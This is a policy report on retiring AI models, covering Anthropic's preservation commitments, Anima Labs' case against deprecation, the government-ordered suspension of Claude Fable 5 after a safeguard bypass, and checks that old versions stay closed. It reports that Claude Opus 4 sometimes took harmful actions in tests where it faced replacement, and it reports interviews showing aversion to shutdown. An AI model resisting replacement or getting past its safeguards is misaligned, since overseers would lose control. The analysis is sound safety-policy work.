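In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, but the company doesn't promise to act on them.

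Anthropic gives four reasons: the loss to users, the loss to researchers, a possible effect on the models' welfare, and a safety risk. The evidence for the safety risk comes from tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. It mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic thinks that making retirement less worrying for models, alongside training, could reduce this behavior. The tests show that the behavior can occur in an artificial situation, but not that storing weights or interviewing models makes it rarer, which is the claim the policy depends on.

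Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve requests liberally, but makes no similar promise for other models. Anthropic also publishes essays written by Opus 3, because the model's interview answers included a wish to share its "musings and reflections".

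Many people will doubt that a language model has any interests to protect. The Decoder expresses this doubt in its headline, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models and defends these steps as cheap precautions. That defense is reasonable for storing weights, which costs little, but weaker for steps that are more expensive or leave a known jailbreak usable.

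The interviews give little support for keeping public access. Opus 3's answers described it as at peace with its retirement, and a blog can run without public access to the model. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6, the informal name for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot, gave generally neutral answers about its retirement. Its requests were for a standard interview process and better support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic could meet all of these requests with the API closed. But Anthropic warns that the answers can depend on context and on how far the model trusts the company, so they are weak evidence either way.

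Opus 3 was also an easy model to keep available. It dates from March 2024, and people can download far more capable models, so it probably adds very little to what a misuser could do. Keeping Opus 4.8 available in the same way would give misusers a more useful model, since it often complied with requests for exploits in the AI4I study. Anthropic hasn't said whether its current classifiers cover Opus 3.

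### The argument that retirement harms alignment

Anima Labs, a research group that studies language models, goes much further than Anthropic. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) argue that companies should avoid retiring models at all while so much about them is uncertain. They argue that models already show something like a drive to continue existing, whether or not they are conscious, and that training may hide this drive without removing it. Later models also learn from text about how companies treated earlier ones. If that text describes routine disposal, the later models may come to treat people as adversaries. In their view, the benefits of retirement are small, so even a modest chance of this outcome would be reason enough to wait.

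The main evidence comes from 630 interviews with 14 Claude models. Anima Labs used three other AI models as interviewers, chosen for their different starting assumptions, and reports signs of aversion to ending in every generation of Claude it studied. But the choice of interviewer affected responses about retirement more than it affected any other measure. Sonnet 3.6 showed the strongest aversion, although it had seemed neutral to Anthropic, and Anima Labs concludes that Anthropic's interview missed something. An equally good explanation is that models trained on human writing produce fearful or calm answers depending on how someone asks, and nobody has yet found a way to tell which answer to believe.

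The weakest step in the argument is the claim that retiring a model affects how later models behave. Tessera and Janus offer no experiment that compares models trained on different accounts of retirement, though a small one seems feasible. But if a company keeps a model running because the model or its admirers resist retirement, later models may learn that resistance works. Anima Labs replies that refusing to give in only redirects the pressure toward other concessions.

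Anima Labs also responds to the claim that old models are a jailbreak risk, arguing that serious attacks need the newest capabilities and that anyone turned away from an old closed model can download an open one. Its example is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organizations, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. This argument is strong for Claude 3 Opus but much weaker for closed models that open ones have only just matched or haven't matched yet. The Claude models that were new enough for that campaign in 2025 were old versions by December 2026.

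Of the positions here, Anima Labs's comes closest to requiring open public access. Anima Labs counts a model as partly deprecated if the company removes it from the API or requires a cumbersome approval process for access. It doesn't accept storing the weights as a substitute, because the conversations, communities and habits that formed around the model break up while it is unavailable. But it suggests two compromises: giving researchers access with closer monitoring and limits on use, and handing old models to a foundation that would run them and take on the legal responsibility.

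A foundation could be a good host for very old models. For recent ones, it would be one more access route to check, run by an organization that might have less money for classifiers and might miss misuse that the original provider would recognize. Anima Labs also proposes retiring models only when demand falls, as an improvement on the present system. That would keep the most popular old versions available longest, and those versions have the most applications to attack.

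### Costs and unmet interests

Every arrangement except storage also costs money to run. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Anima Labs disputes that this justifies retirement, noting that Sonnet 3.6 was still among the more popular models on OpenRouter when Anthropic deprecated it. A reader of the LessWrong post *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* asked how OpenAI could offer around a hundred models if the cost was so high. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures that would settle the question.

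| Arrangement | Interests left unmet | Exposure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher access | Attached users, device makers, and researchers whom the provider turns away | Misuse by an approved researcher or with a stolen key |
| Access by request | People who don't apply or can't meet the conditions | Depends on how strictly the provider screens, plus any applications it approves |
| Open access behind current classifiers | Studies of behavior the classifiers block, and products that need the whole system to stay the same | Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers, and harms they don't cover |
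| Stored weights without service | Everyone who needs the model now | Theft of the weights |

How quickly each group needs an answer also affects the cost. A researcher can usually wait a few days, so a provider could load an old model once a week, run every approved request together and shut it down. A person in a conversation or a patient using a medical device can't wait, so the provider would have to keep the model running all the time.

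## Choosing a way to close the window and checking that it worked

Researchers, device makers and users attached to an old version lose something when a host withdraws it, so a provider has good reason to choose the least disruptive measure that works. The table lists six measures, from least to most disruptive. The times are rough estimates, except for immediate withdrawal, which Anthropic once did on its own API in under five hours.

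| Measure | Time to take effect | What it leaves open | Main cost | Case it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backport a filter | Hours to build, often days to reach every host | Attacks that get past it, and hosts that haven't installed it | Computing power and blocked harmless requests | An old version with many applications |
| Disable a risky feature | Hours to days | Attacks that don't need the feature | Applications that use the feature break | A jailbreak that depends on one setting or tool |
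| Bar new customers | About a day | Existing customers, stolen accounts and all attacks on applications | Very little for current users | A version that is already on its way out |
| Require approval | Days to weeks | Misuse by approved customers, and attacks on their applications | Staff time, and customers who can't qualify | A version that a few known customers need |
| Shorten notice | Weeks to months | Everything until the new date | More applications break | A moderate risk that no filter can reduce |
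| Withdraw at once | Hours | Other versions with the same weakness | Every application on the version breaks | Serious harm that is under way or likely within days |

The choice depends first on whether the attacker is a customer using the old version directly or someone attacking an application built on it. Barring new customers does not stop attacks on existing applications. A filter helps against both kinds of attacker, but it only slows down a customer who can keep trying.

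A backported filter is usually the first thing to try because most applications keep working, though it can still annoy their users. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Filters work better when the provider can also look for attacks in stored traffic, as Anthropic does for its Covered Models on every host. A provider could require the same storage for an old version, but customers who chose that version because nobody stores their data would object. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system AWS built with Anthropic, may reduce this conflict. AWS says qualifying customers will be able to use Covered Models while keeping the data in their own part of the cloud.

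Disabling a feature is quick and easy to verify, but it works against few jailbreaks. For instance, it might work against an attack that relies on a tool for running code. The provider has to switch the feature off in every API version that still works.

A provider can bar customers in stages, as OpenAI is doing with its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never used the service. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January 6, 2027. For an old model, the second stage would cut off dormant accounts, which a thief could otherwise use for some time before the owner noticed.

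Exemptions for existing customers often have commercial reasons. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop six models on September 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that individual subscribers on annual plans would keep Sonnet 4.6. An exemption like this is reasonable for people who have paid for a year, but it lets both kinds of attacker keep reaching the old model.

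### How much notice to give

Longer notice gives developers more time to move before their applications break, but it leaves applications that haven't moved exposed for longer. In the earlier example, 1,000 applications run on the old version and their number halves every 90 days. The table adds how many applications still use the version when it shuts down, all of which break.

| Shutdown after | Applications that break | Application-days without a filter | Application-days with a 90% filter from day 7 |
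|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 898 | 13,300 | 7,500 |
| 60 days | 630 | 48,000 | 10,900 |
| 180 days | 250 | 97,000 | 16,000 |
| 365 days | 60 | 122,000 | 18,300 |

A year's notice with the filter causes less than 40% of the exposure of 60 days' notice without it, and breaks about a tenth as many applications. A provider that can't backport a filter would have to shut the version down within 17 days to match the exposure of 180 days with a filter, which would break 88% of the applications.

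The example also shows how the two kinds of harm trade off. Each day, every remaining application adds one application-day of exposure, and (ln 2)/90, or 0.77%, of the remaining applications leave. Longer notice therefore adds about 130 application-days of exposure (1/0.0077) for each application it saves from breaking. If each application receives one attack every 100 days and one attack in 20 succeeds, longer notice saves about 15 applications for each additional successful attack. With the filter in place, it saves about 150.

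Whether preventing one successful attack justifies breaking 15 applications depends on what the attack does. Breaking 15 hobby projects is justified if it prevents a leak of medical records, but the longer notice is probably better if the attack only gets a shop's chatbot to swear.

The more slowly developers migrate, the more exposure longer notice adds for each application it keeps from breaking. If the number of applications still on the old version halves only once a year, longer notice adds about 530 application-days of exposure for each one. If nobody moves until requests fail, as Kim's study suggests is common, longer notice adds exposure without keeping any applications from breaking. The example assumes that developers move at the same speed whatever the deadline, but a short deadline makes some of them hurry, so 60 days' notice would probably break fewer than 630 applications.

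Each extra day of notice lengthens the exposure window for customer misuse by a day, unless the provider has applied a fix that works against that misuse.

### OpenAI's safety exception

OpenAI can give less than its minimum notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", but it doesn't mark any shutdown on its current list as using this exception.

The models most likely to have been retired for safety reasons are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, because OpenAI gave three months' notice for them instead of six. But a company worried about an active danger would be unlikely to keep the models available for another 92 days, and OpenAI may just have wanted to stop paying to run them.

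OpenAI's handling of gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a preview model for cybersecurity work, is evidence that the exception is not used often. OpenAI's ordinary rules for preview models allowed it to withdraw the model with about two weeks' notice, but it gave 88 days. Access may already have been restricted, though, which would have made withdrawal less urgent.

The public list therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever used the exception for an old version. It would if OpenAI gave a short reason beside each date that is earlier than the promised minimum allows.

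### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented emergency withdrawal involved Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers soon got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained the exploit demonstration described earlier.

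On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem in a phone call with the US government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces everything that followed to that call. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first, and Jassy's concerns were about the most advanced models in general.

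Accounts of the next day conflict. 张's *Fable 5被封禁前24小时*, a Chinese summary of American press reports, describes three rounds of calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officials wanted Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily and work with them on a fix. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. A White House official said the government turned to export controls only after hours of asking for cooperation, while a person close to Anthropic said the government had simply set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat.

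That afternoon, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the department's letter threatened prosecution. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness.

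Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if every model were recalled over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

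Later tests mostly support Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. The company found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the original and the new safeguards extremely strong. Both claims are Anthropic's account of its own product. The government also objected to how the company had responded to a warning, and testing the model can't settle that objection.

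The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider that wants to restrict an old version to certain customers in an emergency needs to know beforehand which ones qualify.

### How quickly the hosts acted

The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word message about once a minute until it stopped answering. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's public status notice, and the same service's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the one from AWS. Together they give this timeline for the evening of June 12:

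| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works for Willison in Anthropic's app and coding tool |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:58 p.m. | Willison's last successful API request |
| 9:59 p.m. | The API returns error 404 |

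Willison therefore lost access through Anthropic's API 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The status page had announced the suspension 69 minutes before that, so the announcement doesn't show when access ended. Similarly, Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) confirms when AWS posted its notice, but access through Bedrock may have ended earlier or later. GitHub (2026) also removed Fable 5 from every part of Copilot that day.

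Customers had no time to prepare. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 9, 2027 as the earliest end date for the model on Bedrock, with at least six months in the Legacy state before that, but the suspension came 362 days before that date. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), running sessions failed and new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8. Willison's requests returned only an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Both accounts can be right, because some products switch models automatically and others leave the switch to the developer.

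The models returned in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 with the new classifier, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

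The episode is good evidence that a provider can shut off a model on its own API within hours and get its partners to act on the same day. It also shows that a published minimum lifetime doesn't protect customers from an emergency. But it is weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to withdraw an *old* version suddenly, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and most of its users could go back to the model they had used the week before. An old version may have thousands of applications pinned to it, some using fine-tuned models, whose developers haven't tested any replacement.

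The withdrawal of Fable 5 is also weak evidence about what companies do by choice, because Anthropic declined when officials asked and withdrew the model only under a legal order. A provider might withdraw an old version sooner because it earns less money, or later because there would be less news coverage.

The suspension did little to keep the exploit demonstration from customers, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and could also produce it. To stop people from getting a certain kind of help, a provider has to withdraw or protect every version that gives it.

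### Checking that a route is closed

After an old version's own name stops working, customers may still reach it through an alias, a fine-tuned copy, a product feature or a fallback. The first three rows of the table apply when the host has retired the version, and the last three also apply when it stays open behind a filter.

| Check | Expected result | How a failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Call the exact snapshot name on every route | An error saying the model is unavailable | A normal answer that names the old snapshot |
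| Call every alias | An error, or an answer from a newer snapshot | The response names the old snapshot |
| Call fine-tuned versions | An error | The fine-tuned model still answers |
| Try each product feature and subscription plan | A newer or protected version answers | One feature or plan still uses the unprotected version |
| Repeat the original attack and some rewordings | A block or a refusal | A harmful answer, perhaps only after many attempts |
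| Send a harmless request that triggers a fallback | A protected version answers | The response names the unprotected version |

The tester should call the old version from an account that had access before the closure, and call a current model from the same account each time. If both calls fail, the cause is probably the account or an outage. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) describes such an outage on June 17, when most of Copilot's advanced chat models disappeared from the menu or returned "model not available" for about 69 minutes. A faulty configuration change caused the outage, and none of those models had been retired.

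An error on one route to a model is weak evidence about the other routes, even on the same host. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes several attempts to reach the model on the day it returned. A request through Bedrock's US routing profile, which spreads traffic over three American regions, got a normal answer. The global profile returned a server error from Virginia and an error about data retention settings from Tokyo. A second Bedrock interface returned 404 in all five regions tested, with a message that the model "does not exist".

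Someone who had tried only the second interface would have concluded that Fable 5 was still unavailable on Bedrock. The same mistake with an old version would be more dangerous, because the tester would report the route as closed while customers kept using the model. A 404 should count as closure only for the interface and region that returned it. A server error is inconclusive, and an error about account settings means the tester must correct them and retry.

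One call per route may not be enough, because hosts spread requests over many servers and may update them in stages. If 5% of the servers still ran the old version, a single call would miss it 95% of the time, and a tester would need 59 calls for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. These figures assume that each call goes to a random server, so it helps to spread the calls over several hours.

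The tester should rely on the model name attached to the response, because asking the model is unreliable. When Classmethod asked Fable 5 to confirm its name, it replied only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, which would be true of dozens of versions. Asking a model which versions are available is also unreliable, because its training data ends before its release. Anthropic put a summary of the suspension in Opus 5's system prompt for that reason, as Willison noted in August.

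A tester who checks only the chat menu can overlook product features that still use the old model. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced that most of Copilot had stopped offering GPT-5.2 on June 5, but that Copilot's code review still used it. Code review reads code that other people have written, so hidden instructions in that code could still reach the old model.

Fallbacks can also hide an old version. A provider could stop customers from requesting Opus 4.8 by name but still send Fable 5's flagged requests to it. The tester can trigger the fallback with a harmless question about a blocked subject and read the model name in the response. If the old version answers, the tester should also run the original attack through the fallback.

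If the measure was a filter, the main test is to run the attack against the old version. The tester should first send a harmless request to confirm that the version still answers, since an outage would also stop the attack. A few hundred attempts on each host give a much more reliable result than a handful. The tester should also count how many ordinary requests the filter blocks, because a host may later loosen a filter that blocks too many if customers complain.

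Repeating the checks shows when a route closed and whether it has reopened. Willison's script recorded the closing time to within about a minute. During the suspension, AI Pulse's monitoring site, *Claude Fable 5 Status*, called the model every five minutes through Anthropic's API and OpenRouter. Daily calls are enough for most old versions, but they should continue for some weeks after the closure because hosts sometimes postpone a retirement or restore a model.

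### Duties under company frameworks and the law

A provider's own safety policy or the law may also require it to keep protecting an old version. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework based the required safeguards on what a model can do. Under that approach, an old model that has passed a capability threshold needs the matching safeguards, but one that never passed it, such as Claude Sonnet 4 at its launch, doesn't need them just because a newer model does.

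After the suspension, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether the preliminary protections would cover older versions, and it launched a program at the same time for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

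The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, including after release. A jailbreak that undermines the safety case for an old model could therefore require a new assessment. Signatories should also update their safety reports every six months, with some exceptions, but only for their most capable models. The regular reports may therefore stop covering a superseded version just as its safeguards begin to fall behind.

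The AI Act, as adopted, also gives providers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4o from its API more than six months before that deadline.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a fix in a newer version doesn't by itself require a new report on the old one. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers actual harm and loss of control, so a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm probably wouldn't count. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which probably excludes many old versions.

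A buyer shouldn't assume that any of these rules requires a provider to backport a particular fix. If the buyer needs that fix, the contract should name the snapshot and set a deadline for protecting or withdrawing it.

### What a closure statement must contain

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's return is better than most statements of this kind. It names the model, describes the attack, and says that the new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also says that older models could produce the same demonstration. But it doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99%, or say whether every cloud platform would have the new classifier in place when it restored the model.

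A reader can judge a claim that an exposure window has closed only if the statement gives these facts:

- the attack and the kind of harm it makes possible
- the exact name of every affected snapshot, including fine-tuned versions
- every route to those snapshots, and who can still use each one
- the measure taken on each route, with the date and time it took effect
- the test on each route, including the type of account, the number of attempts, the attack success rate and the judging rule
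- the exceptions, such as exempt accounts, dedicated capacity, and products that use the old version as a fallback
- any other version that gives the same help
- who ran the checks, and when they will repeat them

For an invented model, such a statement might say that a new classifier has protected the March 2025 snapshot on the provider's API since 14:00 UTC on June 8. The next day, the original attack and 50 rewordings failed in all 300 attempts from an existing customer's account. A partner's cloud won't have the classifier until June 20, so about 400 existing customers there can still use the jailbreak. Two companies with dedicated capacity have declined the classifier and will lose access on July 1.
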